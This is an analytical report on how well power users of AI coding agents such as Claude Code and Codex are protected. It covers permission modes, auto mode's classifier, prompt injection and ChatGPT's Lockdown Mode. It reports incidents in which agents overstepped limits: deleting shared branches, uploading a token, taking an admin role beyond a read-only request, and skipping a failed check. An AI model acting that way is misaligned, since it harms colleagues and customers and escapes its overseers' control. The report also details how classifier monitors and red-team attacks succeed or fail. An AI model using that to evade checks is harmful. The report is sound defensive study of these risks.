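# Power Users as the Least Protected Population in AI Deployments

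## Who power users are and what protects ordinary users

In computing, a power user is someone who uses a program's advanced features. Applied to AI, the term means anyone who uses a system in a mode that gives it wide access or few restrictions. Most people use AI in a chat window, where the company that runs the service decides what the system can access. Power users work outside that arrangement. Developers run coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on their own machines. Other people connect an assistant to their email, files or databases. Vetted specialists, many of them in computer security, get models that refuse fewer requests. In internal deployment, staff of AI companies use their employer's models for daily work, sometimes before the public can. Researchers who run evaluations may remove restrictions on purpose to find out what a model can do.

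Power users are defined by the mode they use and not by their skill, because one often occurs without the other. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Software workers were the largest occupational group, followed by people in business and finance, design, management and the sciences. The researchers rated expertise task by task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. A lawyer who has an agent write a script for checking contracts is using a tool with the same reach as a systems engineer's. A photographer who lost files to a coding agent was also a power user.

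### How an agent works

An agent is an AI model that acts in steps by calling tools. A tool is an action that the surrounding software makes available to the model, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a request over the network. Without tools, a model can only produce text. The model reads the request and the rest of its context, chooses a next step, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until the task looks finished. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who wants some failing tests fixed. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and opens the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. In the 400,000 sessions, each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

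Those actions carry the user's own authority, because an agent on a laptop normally runs under the account of whoever started it. Lazzaro (2025), in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, quotes John Cranney, an engineering executive at the security firm Secure Code Warrior: "Agentic coding tools work within the privilege level of the developer executing them." That privilege often extends beyond the files on the developer's machine to credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system. Some of these may open a production system, the live one that customers depend on. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can access whatever files, credentials and network connections its environment offers.

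Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do damage with this access. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user would have approved. It may misjudge what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it wrote the list. Or an attacker may have used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content an AI system reads to divert it from the user's task to the attacker's.

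Prompt injection is the hardest of the four to engineer away. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the application. A language model can't keep instructions and data strictly apart, as database software can, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He therefore thinks the flaw may never be fully fixed. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. The same planted text, given to the same model, can do more harm to a user who has connected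 more tools.

Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries back the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies among them, named privilege escalation (a system ending up with more access than it should have) and gaps in accountability among the new risks of agentic AI.

### One mistaken request in three settings

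In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper asks an AI system to empty a folder called Archive, believing it contains only duplicates. The folder actually holds the only copies of last year's invoices, and it syncs to a drive that two colleagues share.

In a chat window with no tools, the model can only explain how to empty a folder. It might also suggest looking inside first. The bookkeeper has to go to the folder to follow the instructions, and may see the invoices there.

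An agent with permission prompts lists the folder, prepares the deletion, and asks the user to approve it before carrying it out. The prompt shows the folder's name and maybe the number of files. Seeing 312 files could make the bookkeeper hesitate, but after forty routine approvals the same morning, the bookkeeper could also click through this one like the others.

The third agent has no confirmation prompts. It lists the folder and deletes the contents within a second or two, and the sync then removes the colleagues' copies. A careful model might notice that the files are not duplicates and ask about them, but if it doesn't, nobody has a chance to stop the deletion.

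The model and the mistake are the same in each setting, but the number of chances to catch the mistake differs. Claude Code now also has an auto mode, which falls between the last two settings. In this mode a second model, the classifier, decides whether an action may run, instead of the user. Anthropic has the classifier block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, but a user can clear many such blocks by naming the action and its target specifically enough. The bookkeeper named the folder, so the classifier might not have stopped the mistake. This kind of check is well suited to an agent that oversteps its instructions, but it probably helps less when the user's instructions are wrong.

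### The layers of protection and who controls them

A hardening measure is any setting, filter, check or technical boundary that someone adds to make a deployed AI system safer. The usual measures form layers, and different people control different layers.

The company that builds a model trains it to refuse harmful requests, keep to the user's task and ignore planted instructions. This training applies in every mode, but its strength varies considerably. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by the outside firm Trajectory Labs on software versions from July 2026. Prompt injections succeeded in 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's newest models with permission prompts and extra safeguards off, and in 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's full-access mode. The gap between the two firms should be treated with some caution, because Anthropic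 commissioned the test and it left out both companies' own browser safeguards. The test does show that a user who turns off every permission prompt can still have some protection.

The company also controls refusals and filters. A refusal comes from the model itself, while a filter is a separate check on the model's inputs or outputs. Both can block legitimate requests. In 2025, OpenAI put a newer model into Operator, its browser-using agent. The model refused every test request for help with illicit activities, but it also refused some legitimate requests, with an over-refusal rate of 0.13, down from 0.3 for its predecessor. Vetted-access programmes exist largely for people whose legitimate requests would otherwise be refused.

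Users control permission prompts. The company sets the default mode, but users can change it unless their employer locks it. In Claude Code's least restrictive mode, bypass mode, the agent acts without permission prompts except in a few cases, such as before deleting a home directory, and users can turn those prompts off too. Anthropic states that bypass mode offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions. Prompts also become less effective with repetition, and Claude Code users approve 97% of them.

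A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes it from the approval policy. The sandbox determines what Codex can do, and the policy determines when Codex has to ask. On a user's own machine, Codex by default can write only inside the current project and has no network access. The operating system enforces both limits, so they work without anyone paying attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox contains even a successful prompt injection. But tasks that need the network or the rest of the machine run into the boundary, and the user can switch it off. In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on, and since it restricts only shell commands, Anthropic does not consider it sufficient by itself for unattended work. Consumer products leave less of this to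 the user. The agent described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) came with a remote browser and a terminal whose network access OpenAI had limited before release.

Limited credentials reduce what an agent can do inside a system. An administrator can issue a read-only key, or one that expires in an hour. In cloud sessions on its own servers, Anthropic keeps the user's credential for GitHub, the code-hosting service, out of the agent's machine and supplies a short-lived substitute. Codex's cloud version removes configured secrets before the agent starts work. On a laptop, the user or the employer is responsible for limiting credentials, and many keys remain from earlier projects. One incident in Anthropic's internal log began when an agent failed to log in and started searching the machine's settings for other tokens it could use.

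Monitoring means recording what the agent did and having a person or program review the record. OpenAI can monitor what passes through its servers. Codex can also export detailed logs of activity on the user's machine, but OpenAI leaves this off by default to keep local runs self-contained. This default is better for privacy, but a developer working alone may have no log export to consult after an accident.

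The last protection is backups, which are left almost entirely to the user. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it and can restore it later, but Anthropic notes that this does not protect remote databases or live deployments. Codex checks whether a folder is under version control, which stores past versions of a project, and recommends read-only access if it is not.

Control shifts from the company to the user at the lower layers. In a hosted chat or agent product, the company controls nearly every layer, including the machine the agent runs on. A developer running a local agent gets the trained model from the company but must set up much of the rest or rely on defaults.

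### User protections and misuse safeguards

Hardening measures also differ in whom they protect. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, written for the first version of that agent, divided the dangers into harmful tasks, model mistakes and prompt injections. In a harmful task, the user asks for something that would hurt others. In a model mistake, the agent does something the user didn't want, and in a prompt injection, an outsider uses the agent against the user.

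Misuse safeguards, such as refusals and filters, protect other people from what a user might do with the model. User protections, such as permission prompts, limited credentials and backups, keep the user and the user's data safe from the agent's errors and from attackers. Training serves both purposes, and monitoring or a sandbox that blocks the network can too.

A mode can weaken one kind of protection and leave the other in place. A developer in bypass mode has given up prompts, but the model will still refuse to help with a crime. A vetted security specialist may have a model that answers questions it would refuse from the public, inside a tool with every prompt and boundary intact. The specialist is less restricted, but not necessarily less protected. An evaluation can weaken both kinds at once when researchers remove refusals to measure a capability and also give the model tools.

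When power users lack protection, other people can be harmed too. If a developer's agent deletes a production database, the developer has to deal with the failure, and the customers lose their records.

### The claim and the reasons to doubt it

The claim tested here is that people using modes with wide access or few restrictions have fewer working user protections than ordinary users of the same company's products, and that the mode is the reason. A case counts against the claim if an ordinary user would have lacked the same protection, or if the protection was switched on and failed. The claim as a whole is false if power users generally have other protections that make up the difference. Counting accidents would not settle the question, because people who give an agent more access can expect more and larger accidents even with equal protection.

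One reason for doubt is that experts may supervise better than any prompt does. In Anthropic's study of expertise, sessions that ran into trouble still ended in verified success 15% of the time for experts and 4% for novices. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced Claude Code users let more sessions run without approving each step, but they also interrupt more often, at about 9% of steps against 5% for new users. This is evidence of skill at finishing tasks, and avoiding damage may take other habits. Experts also set off longer runs, with about twelve actions per instruction against five for novices. Professional background made little difference among the 1,053 paid testers in an experiment that Anthropic describes, and 13.6% of them stopped a clearly dangerous command when it appeared in a permission prompt.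 The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and people may check more carefully when they do.

Power users may also have accepted the risk knowingly. Before the first interactive session in bypass mode, Claude Code asks the user to accept responsibility for what happens without permission checks, and OpenAI labels the corresponding Codex setting dangerous. It would be odd to call people neglected because a company let them do what they asked to do. But they are still unprotected after they consent. Claude Code records the acceptance and skips the warning in later sessions, and colleagues and customers whose data the agent can reach never saw the warning.

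The most serious objection to the claim may be that some power users have protections no consumer gets. Anthropic lets organisations impose managed settings that individual users cannot override. OpenAI (2026) reports that its own staff run Codex in a compulsory sandbox with a list of permitted network destinations, and that an AI system and then the security team examine the logs when something looks unusual. An engineer there has both wide access and a good deal of protection. A freelancer can install the same Codex without an administrator, a security team or exported logs, so the gap in protection between those two power users may well be wider than the gap between either of them and a chat user.

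## Claude Code: from permission prompts to automatic checks

A freelancer who installs Claude Code decides how closely to supervise it by choosing a permission mode. Until August 2026, the default was manual mode, in which the program asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or use the network. Many developers tired of the prompts and found ways to stop them. Anthropic then had a second AI model review actions instead and made that the default. Its figures on both arrangements show in some detail what power users lose when they stop approving actions themselves.

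### The permission modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes, which differ in what the agent may do without asking.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Reading, plus edits and common file commands inside the project | Code the user will review afterwards |
| Plan | Reading and exploring; edits wait until the user approves a plan | Studying a project before changing it |
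| Auto | Whatever the classifier does not block | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only what the user allowed in advance; the rest fails | Automated scripts |
| Bypass | Almost everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

A sandbox works alongside these modes. A user in manual mode can let sandboxed commands run without prompts, which reduces interruptions while still limiting what the commands can access. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. By default, the agent can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode the retry needs no approval, but a stricter setting disables these retries.

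Bypass mode still keeps a few protections. Rules that forbid particular actions apply in every mode. Before the agent deletes a critical folder, a prompt appears in the terminal, and Claude Code refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. A project's settings file can't start a session in bypass mode, so a downloaded project can't remove the prompts that way.

But having bypass available also weakens plan mode, according to Anthropic's current documentation. In a terminal session that started with bypass available, the model is still told to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts goes through without a permission prompt. Someone who switches to plan mode for safety in such a session gets less protection than they probably expect.

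### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic used examples from its internal log of agent misbehaviour to illustrate what auto mode should block. In one incident, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel lines of work, from a shared code repository. In others, it uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a production database. When a user asked Claude to "cancel my job", it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. When a pre-release check failed, the agent retried with an option that skips the check. Anthropic attributes the first three incidents to overeagerness. They are useful evidence because they happened inside the company that makes the agent, where staff presumably know how it behaves better than most customers.

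The branch deletion illustrates how auto mode works step by step. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks out those that match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them.

Claude Code first compares each action with the rules that the user or the employer has written. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python script. Many users write such rules for convenience in manual mode, and if they stayed active, the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. Claude Code restores the rules when the user leaves auto mode.

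If no rule settles the matter, read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without further checks. Listing the branches would normally pass here, because it changes nothing. Anthropic lets edits through because the user can review them later with version control. Sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are exceptions, and the user gets a prompt the first time the agent tries to read something outside the project.

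Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and actions through connected services. The classifier starts with a fast filter that answers only yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass the filter and run. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. It checks the action against more than twenty rules on what to block, then a short list of exceptions, and then whether the user authorised this particular action. Deleting shared branches matches a rule because it is destructive and hard to reverse. The classifier should block the deletion because the request to clean up old branches was vague and might have referred only to copies on the user's own machine.

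The agent then receives the refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return. In March 2026, Claude Code would end the run at that point if nobody was there to answer, for example when a script had started the agent. Now the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working. This is more convenient for long jobs, but it also means that an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful no longer has to stop at that point.

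Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's flawed reasoning therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text that an attacker planted in a web page doesn't reach it. However, the classifier can't tell whether a job number came from a real search or the agent made it up. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Leaving out the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

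The agent itself still has to read web pages and files, so auto mode screens those separately. A program on Anthropic's servers scans each tool result before the agent reads it. If the text looks like a prompt injection, the program adds a warning but leaves the text in place. An injection can succeed only if the agent acts on it despite any warning and the classifier then accepts the resulting action as something the user wanted.

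Agents can also delegate tasks to other agents. The receiving agent treats the task as a user's request, which could make an unauthorised task look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task at handover, checks each action, and reviews the work at the end. In that final review, it can only attach a warning to the report.

Users can set limits in ordinary language, for instance by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier treats such a limit as a reason to block an action, but it re-reads the limit from the conversation every time. The limit can therefore be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that needs a guarantee. Users who leave an agent running for hours, as auto mode is meant to allow, are the most likely to lose a limit this way.

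### What the classifier missed in March 2026

Anthropic published its first test results when it released auto mode. On 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, the complete system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, while the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5%. The second check makes auto mode tolerable to use, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the filter would have blocked. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the complete system missed 17%, or about nine. The complete system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company.

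The 17% figure matters most, because Anthropic built auto mode to address overeager agents. But with only 52 cases, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on these same cases, which tends to make results look better than they would on new ones. The set contains only actions that somebody noticed, either because an employee refused them at the time or because someone flagged them later, so nobody knows how the classifier performs on overreach that went unnoticed. The employee refusals are also a small piece of evidence for manual approval, since the permission prompt worked in those cases.

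In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request for a tidier code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

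Whether a 17% miss rate is good depends on what the user was doing before. In bypass mode, all 52 actions would have gone ahead, and auto mode would have stopped about 43 of them. Anthropic wrote that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every prompt. In March it recommended auto mode to people who were already skipping permissions, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still advised people to use it in isolated environments. Five months later Anthropic made it the default for people who had never skipped permissions, on the grounds that hardly anyone reads the prompts carefully.

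### How many people work without approvals

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to the March article, and 97% according to the one Anthropic published in August. Neither figure proves that users were inattentive, because most prompts concern harmless commands that an attentive user would also approve. Anthropic compares the 97% approval rate with users' responses to Claude's plans for a piece of work, 39% of which they reject. The comparison shows that users will push back when they have a real decision to make, but they often reject a plan because they want a different approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

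By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run nearly anything. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A user with these rules can be in manual mode and still have switched off most of its protection without thinking of it that way. 62% of users had at some time used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions probably ran in isolated containers, where Anthropic recommends the mode, so 25% is an upper estimate of the share that started in bypass mode on a machine with anything worth protecting.

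Users rely on auto-approval more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed, so no second model was reviewing the auto-approved actions. Anthropic notes that part of the rise may have occurred because manual approval was the default and people take time to find the settings they prefer.

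### Whether interruptions make up for lost approvals

Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the work, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible as a description of how people work, but interruptions and approvals protect against different things. A prompt holds an action back until the user answers, while an interruption only stops whatever comes next. If the agent is writing the wrong function, a user who stops it after a minute loses only a minute. If it is about to delete a folder, the user can prevent that only by happening to read the command before it runs. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a person might well watch for that long.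 But turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and it seems unlikely that many people watch an agent for that long.

The reasons people give Claude for interrupting it support the same conclusion. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about what they wanted. A few of the corrections must have prevented real damage, but danger is not a separate category among the common reasons. Anthropic also notes in a footnote that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Its own staff, who are surely among the most experienced users, went from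 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions per session are not the same measure as interruptions per turn, but the drop does not fit well with the idea that users supervise Claude more closely as they gain experience.

Most mistakes can be undone, however, so a late interruption is usually good enough. Of nearly a million agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Users also don't lose much when the prompts disappear if they were approving nearly everything anyway. Interruptions are probably a decent substitute for approvals in everyday work, but a poor one for the rare irreversible action, where a user needs protection most.

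Claude provides some of the oversight itself by stopping to ask for clarification, and Anthropic calls this an important kind. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, though it can still ask when the user's request depends on it. The classifier is weakest on ambiguous requests, so auto mode removes some of the questions that might have caught what the classifier misses.

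### The study of paid testers

Anthropic made its case for the new default on 7 August 2026, and it ran or commissioned every test it cited. It sells the product and had a commercial interest in the result, because users at the Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague reviews). That interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but everyone who has chosen what to measure had a stake in the result.

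The most direct comparison between people and the classifier comes from the experiment with 1,053 paid testers mentioned earlier. Each worked on a coding task in an environment made for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The researchers then tested auto mode on the same commands.

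| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. The table also shows that requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the share caught only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers did worse on the commands that auto mode missed than on those it blocked, even though people's different knowledge might have helped them spot what a classifier misses. They refused six of the 116 commands that got past auto mode, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands it blocked.

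Fatigue seems to explain part of this, but it can't be the main explanation, because testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. After 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool, so a real user in manual mode could pass 50 prompts on most working days.

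Some features of the design favour the classifier. The commands were clearly dangerous in themselves, which suits a model that can identify what thousands of commands do. A real user's advantage is knowing that a folder holds the only copy of something, or that a harmless-looking server belongs to a customer. The testers had no chance to use such knowledge because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands, and a stricter judge will always catch more dangerous ones. The low false-alarm rate from March is reassuring, but it comes from an earlier version.

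Even with generous allowances for all of this, the gap is very large. If people working on their own projects were three times as careful as the testers, they would still catch fewer than half of the dangerous commands. The study is strong evidence that an ordinary permission prompt protects its user much less than it appears to. Developers who keep prompts on are therefore less safe than they probably believe, and turning prompts off gives up less protection than one might think.

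### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use, in sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety monitoring had already flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session, from 0 for reversible, local harm to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database counted as a 7. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

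Both percentages in this comparison are shares of flagged sessions. They would be a fair guide to all sessions only if the monitoring flagged both modes at about the same rate, and Anthropic doesn't give those rates. As a hypothetical example, the monitoring might flag 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 400 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more that looks suspicious. Then about six manual sessions and about ten auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and the ranking would reverse. It is just as possible that the monitoring flags manual sessions more often, in which case auto mode would be even better than the percentages suggest.

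The two groups of users may also have differed. Auto mode was still optional, so its users had chosen it, and they may have given the agent different kinds of work. There is also no comparison with bypass mode, which would have been the relevant comparison for the quarter of sessions that started in that mode.

The figures do show that serious unrequested harm happened in sessions where a person had been approving actions, which agrees with the tester study. Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode blocked for its own staff, who use it by default. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, it tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone had asked for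 read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account.

All three are examples of overeagerness, and a sandbox around the employee's shell might not have stopped the last one, because the agent was using access it legitimately had. They also show how much harm a power user's agent can do to people who had not chosen its permission mode, such as the colleagues whose training runs were in progress.

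### Tests with deliberate attacks

Two outside firms tested auto mode by attacking it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The gain carried over to attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so it probably isn't just a patch for known examples. Apollo built its attacks to defeat the classifier, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in daily use.

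Trajectory Labs ran the injection test mentioned earlier in connection with model training. It prepared 72 scenarios in which planted text is meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak sensitive data or commit financial fraud, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, which also uses a model to approve actions, 5.83% succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the comparison may already have been out of date.

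Injections against recent Claude models in bypass mode succeeded 0.09% of the time. If that average covers all three models and all the scenarios, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. None succeeded in auto mode, but a difference between two and zero could easily be chance. The test can't show that auto mode protects these models from injections, because almost none succeeded without it. The low rate in bypass mode is better evidence that the models' training protects them.

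This is evidence against the claim that power users are the least protected. On this test, a developer running a recent Claude model with every check off was much harder to attack than one using a competitor's product with its automatic review on. For prompt injection, the choice of model seems to have mattered more than whether checks were on.

The attacks could have been harder, however, because Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than the models in the test. An attacker who prepared text specifically for the model in use might do better. A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring if someone plants the same text where thousands of agents will read it. The test didn't cover overeager agents that delete the wrong thing while trying to help a user, and bypass mode does nothing to prevent that. Anthropic's warning that bypass mode offers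 no protection against injection is still accurate in the sense that any remaining protection comes from the model rather than the mode.

### Who got the new default, and when

Anthropic released auto mode in stages, beginning in March 2026 with a research preview on the Team plan, which is for smaller organisations. The individual Pro plan followed in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) offered it to people who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. At each stage, users had to turn it on themselves.

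On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers, developers paying through the API and users of the three clouds kept manual approval as their default and could opt in. Anthropic's reason was to give administrators time to review the change, which is reasonable because a large company may have built its security procedures around the prompts. Some of these customers may also have objected to the cost, since the classifier's separate requests still count towards their usage, whereas Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team customers for the classifier's work in August.

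If Anthropic's evidence is right, individual developers with nobody to manage their settings got the more protective default six weeks before companies with security departments did. But these developers had less say in the change, because no administrator reviewed it for them. Those who read prompts carefully but missed the one-time notice lost a check that, by Anthropic's own account in March, may have been better than its replacement.

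According to Anthropic's release notes, auto mode became the default on outside cloud providers on 25 September and on every plan and provider on 28 September. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an outside reference work, confirmed on 12 November that interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations configured for HIPAA, the US law on health records, and on models too old to support the classifier.

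Runs started by a script are another exception. On 29 September Anthropic made auto mode the default for some of these runs, but on 16 October it went back to manual. Nobody is present to approve the agent's requests, so in manual mode they fail unless someone has allowed them beforehand. This is the safest default, but its inconvenience may tempt people who automate their work to switch to bypass mode.

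In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to new sessions in most of its Claude apps, including those for people who don't write code. It said it had used the findings from Claude Code to strengthen the checks in all its products. In this case, the protection reached power users before ordinary users, the opposite of what one would expect if power users were the least protected.

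Administrators can now forbid bypass mode across an organisation, or turn auto mode off. Otherwise, the new default applies only to people who hadn't already chosen a different mode. A developer who has set bypass mode in their personal settings is asked once whether to switch to auto mode. If they decline, every later session still starts in bypass mode.

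## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and the developer tools it leaves out

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off or limits the functions an attacker could use to extract a user's data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the intended users as a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says that most people don't need it. In February 2026 it was available only to organisations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June OpenAI extended it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

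ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex. In June, it also could not run together with Developer Mode, which lets users connect their own tools to ChatGPT.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the functions the setting affects. It turns off Deep Research, which compiles long reports from many web pages, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on the web. ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, so results may be old or missing. It may not show images in its answers and can't download files for analysis, although users can still upload their own. In Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for text and code, users can no longer approve network access for code that ChatGPT has written. The setting doesn't change memory, conversation sharing or the use of conversations to improve models.

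Lockdown Mode's effect on connected apps, such as email or a shared drive, depends on the type of account. On a personal account, it blocks live access and write actions (those that change something in the other service) when they conflict with its protections. In a company-managed workspace, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable all apps and actions, so an employee's protection depends on which ones the administrator leaves available. OpenAI advises administrators to allow no actions in untrusted apps, and no write actions in trusted ones if an attacker could see the result.

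In June, ChatGPT could still use data that it had already copied from an app, because searching the copy sent no request to an outside service. OpenAI retired administrator-managed copying on 16 October and directed customers to live connections, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. The help page still mentions that some workspaces may have indexed sources. A company without them has to give its most cautious staff either a live connection or no connection.

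### Why it cuts connections

To steal data, a prompt injection has to reach a conversation that contains something private and then get the model to send it somewhere the attacker can see. A request to a website is enough, because the request itself can carry the data. Lockdown Mode acts on the sending step by limiting ChatGPT's browsing to cached pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the data stays there even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

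In *OpenAI Help*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains the design with what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three, and the third is usually the easiest to remove without making the system much less useful. Willison thinks well of Lockdown Mode because its limits are deterministic, meaning they apply the same way every time. No AI system decides whether a request looks suspicious, so an attacker has no second model to fool. Anthropic's classifier, by comparison, let some of Apollo Research's attacks through. Deterministic limits can still have gaps, but an attacker can't create them with clever wording.

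OpenAI does not promise that Lockdown Mode prevents all data theft. Data can still leak through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of functions, or undiscovered techniques. The mode also doesn't remove instructions hidden in uploaded files, so they can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. For this reason, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* called it a band-aid. The label fairly describes what happens inside the model, but if David C of the National Cyber Security Centre is right that the flaw may never be fully fixed, limiting what the model can do when an attack succeeds is the sensible response.

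OpenAI has become less reassuring about prompt injection. In June, according to The Decoder, it answered a common question by saying that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", though the impact could grow. By December, it described prompt injection in that answer as a known security risk.

Willison also concluded that if Lockdown Mode is necessary to stop a determined attacker from extracting data, then ChatGPT's normal settings, which most users have, don't reliably stop one.

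### Developer Mode and its warnings

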